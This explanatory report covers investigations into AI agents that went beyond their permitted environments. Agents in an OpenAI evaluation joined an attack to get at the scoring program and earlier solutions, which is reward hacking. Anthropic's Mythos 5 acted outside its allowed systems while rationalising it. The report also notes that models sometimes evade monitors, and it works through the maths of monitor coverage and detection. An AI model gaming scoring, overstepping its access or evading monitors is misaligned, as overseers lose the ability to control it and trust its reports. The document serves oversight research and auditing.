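Anthropic applied two related tools to Mythos 5. The first translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. The model called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the translation indicated that the environment was real. The second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored higher than usual at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

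Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The translation tool's output sometimes includes made-up details, and a phrase such as "building a justification" may only describe what the model was visibly writing.

The control test for the internal research model was also weak. Anthropic found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model chose to stop. If this second group was only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signs in it even if they were equally common in both groups.

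### Why did the agents act?

A model acts as it does because of both the situation it faced and its training. To examine the situational causes, Wijk and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to, or information about, the program that would score their work | 97 |
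| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model, which had to give each agent one main motive, classified about 60% as motivated by the scoring program and about 30% by solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators conclude only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scoring. They had no time to check the classifications carefully. The two leading motives also overlap, because an earlier attempt could reveal how the scoring worked.

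The investigators also had reason to doubt their assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

The agents' actions independently support the conclusion. Well before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They kept going because they mistakenly thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check. More answers would have been of little use to them, while details of the scoring could have helped a great deal. The evidence for the motive is therefore fairly strong for the group, but much weaker for any particular agent.

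Anthropic tested possible causes of Mythos 5's behaviour by changing the transcript. At one decision point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from taking its original route.

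Momentum seems to be part of the explanation. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then.

Causes in training are harder to find. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Influence functions might help investigators choose which training examples to test, but they would still have to retrain the model to confirm the effect.

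Anthropic looked through its training data and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It also trained another version from a midpoint in the released model's training, adding more exercises that reward appropriate behaviour, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the median score was 2 for this version and 4 for the released model. Such exercises apparently reduce the bias, but this result doesn't show what caused it.

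### What is a clean record worth?

AI models have sometimes evaded or weakened the systems that monitor them. Even when a model doesn't try to do this, a record with no flags may mean only that the monitor didn't see bad behaviour or didn't recognise it.

Suppose there is a probability $b$ that a model has committed one serious violation. The records cover a share $c$ of its activity, and the monitor detects a share $d$ of the violations in those records. If we ignore false alarms, the probability of a violation after a clean result is

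$$\frac{b(1-cd)}{1-bcd}$$

If $b$ is 10%, the records cover 60% of activity, and the monitor detects half of the violations in them, a clean result lowers the probability only to 7.2%. With 95% coverage and a 90% detection rate, it falls to 1.6%.

Coverage affected the results of Anthropic's own search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and found a fourth incident there while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It is much better evidence than the first scan, but it provides little evidence about misconduct that doesn't involve the internet.

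A clean result is also stronger evidence if someone has measured the monitor's detection rate. The wider search found all four known incidents, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 95% of cases, testers would have to plant 59 cases and the monitor would have to catch them all. The planted cases should include some where the model's reasoning contains an innocent explanation, because that is why Anthropic's monitor failed.

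Independent access matters because the company under investigation usually decides which records outsiders see. Wijk and colleagues would have missed most of the activity if they had worked only with the records OpenAI first selected. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

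METR is now investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This gives METR a chance to find misconduct that Anthropic's own searches missed.
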